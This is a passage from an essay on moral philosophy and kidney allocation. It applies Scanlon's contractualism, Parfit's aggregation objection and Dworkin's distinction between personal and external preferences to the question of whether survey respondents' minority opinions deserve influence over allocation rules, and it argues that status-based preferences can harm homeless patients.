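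According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, an act is wrong under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may object only on their own behalf, and their objections cannot be added together. The choice between options therefore depends on the strongest individual complaint against each. Under A, someone in the minority gets her fifth choice instead of her second, while under C, someone in the majority gets his second choice instead of his first. If these losses count as burdens, her complaint is stronger and C should be chosen, however many people prefer A.

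Refusing to add up complaints causes trouble when many people each stand to lose as much as one other person does. Suppose a lifeguard can save either five swimmers on one rock or a single swimmer on another. Each swimmer has the same complaint about being left to drown, so the theory seems to recommend a coin toss. Some contractualists reply that a coin toss would treat four of the five swimmers as if they weren't there. They balance the single swimmer against one of the five and let the other four break the tie. When respondents disagree over two options, the same reasoning would let the majority win, while a coin toss would give the minority half the decisions, so neither method gives the minority a share proportional to its size.

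Derek Parfit objects to comparing only individual complaints, using a case in which everyone would otherwise die at 30. One policy lets a single person, Blue, live to 70, while another lets Blue and up to a million others live to 35. Blue stands to lose 35 years and each of the others only five, so comparing individual complaints favours the first policy. Parfit thinks this is clearly wrong. He would let people combine their complaints and give stronger claims to those who are worse off. That seems better for a waiting list, where a formula has to weigh a large benefit to one patient against smaller benefits to many.

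### Whether a view has a claim of its own

Applying any of these theories to survey respondents assumes that people have some claim to have their moral judgements followed. Respondents have less at stake than patients, who may die if they don't get a kidney, because a respondent may never learn that their view lost.

Chang describes Dworkin's distinction between personal preferences, about what someone gets herself, and external preferences, about what others should get. A white applicant might support a law school that excludes black students because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin would count only personal preferences because otherwise, he argues, a person's chances would depend on how much others respect or like him.

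Respondents in the kidney surveys chose between strangers, so nearly all their answers were external preferences. If Dworkin is right, a calculation of welfare should leave out those answers, including the ones that express no prejudice.

H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. Chang agrees that Dworkin's charge of "double counting" assumes what it needs to prove, but he keeps a version of the distinction. He warns that a utilitarian who counts people's political and moral opinions becomes "in part, a political pollster" and may sacrifice some people's interests to a theory that the utilitarian thinks is false.

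Strength of feeling doesn't create a claim either. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) argues that judging claims only by people's preferences conflicts strongly with our intuitions about which claims are urgent. A respondent may care more intensely about keeping kidneys from drinkers than an exhausted patient cares about getting a kidney, but the patient's claim is more urgent. Scanlon admits that the objective standard people seem to use instead is hard to justify.

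These arguments weaken the case for saying that people benefit when a rule follows their opinion, but they don't weaken the case for voting. A voter, rather than her opinion, has a claim to an equal say, and she can have that say even when she loses. If everyone in a minority changed their minds, nobody could complain that the rule no longer followed their old opinion in 20% of disputes. But if a fifth of patients stopped getting kidneys, they would have a complaint whatever they thought of the rule.

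If that is right, average rank and minority rank are at best indirect measures of fairness to respondents. An agency should also check whether a group's answers could have changed any decisions. A minority that always gets its second choice because the majority likes that policy may be satisfied without having any influence.

### When serving an opinion minority harms patients

Some people with minority views want certain patients treated worse for reasons most people reject. Hosseini and colleagues cite research in which members of the public and professionals prioritised patients partly by social role, and Moral Machine respondents favoured people of higher status.

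Suppose 20% of respondents want professionals to come before homeless people, and the other 80% think status should not count. A kidney exchange has 100 ties, each between a professional and a homeless patient who are otherwise alike. If it tosses a coin each time, homeless patients get about 50 of the kidneys. If it gives the 20% a proportional share of the decisions, 20 ties go to the professional and a coin decides the other 80, so homeless patients get about 40.

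The opinion minority now sees its preferred patient get the kidney 60 times instead of 50, so its satisfaction rises. The homeless patients, who are the affected minority, lose a fifth of their transplants. None of the four satisfaction measures would directly show this loss, because each is based on how respondents feel about the result. Even if some homeless patients had taken the survey, they would count only as a few more respondents.

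A homeless patient who is denied a kidney by a coin toss loses as much as one who is denied it because of his status, but contractualism can still distinguish the two cases. The *Contractualism* entry explains that someone can reject a racist principle even if a random one would impose an identical burden, because the racist principle also fails to respect him as a person. A patient could object to ranking by status on the same ground, even if the exchange rarely did it. Cutting the status view's share to 5% would reduce the expected loss from ten kidneys to 2.5, but the objection would remain. Chang likewise wants a liberal theory to exclude such preferences entirely, because a discounted preference can still prevail if enough people hold it.

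Excluding the status view would make its holders less satisfied, which seems acceptable, but any exclusion needs a public justification. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting which views a system excludes, who set the limit, and whether it suppresses some populations more than others.

Other conflicts are harder to settle by exclusion. A minority might want to give age more weight than the majority does, because younger patients have more years to gain. That view is reasonable, but if it had some influence on the rule, fewer kidneys would go to older patients. In the British survey, by contrast, ethnic minority patients cared less about tissue matching, and following their view would probably have helped patients like them. Before an agency gives an opinion minority more influence, it should simulate the change and count the transplants that each group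 of patients would gain or lose.
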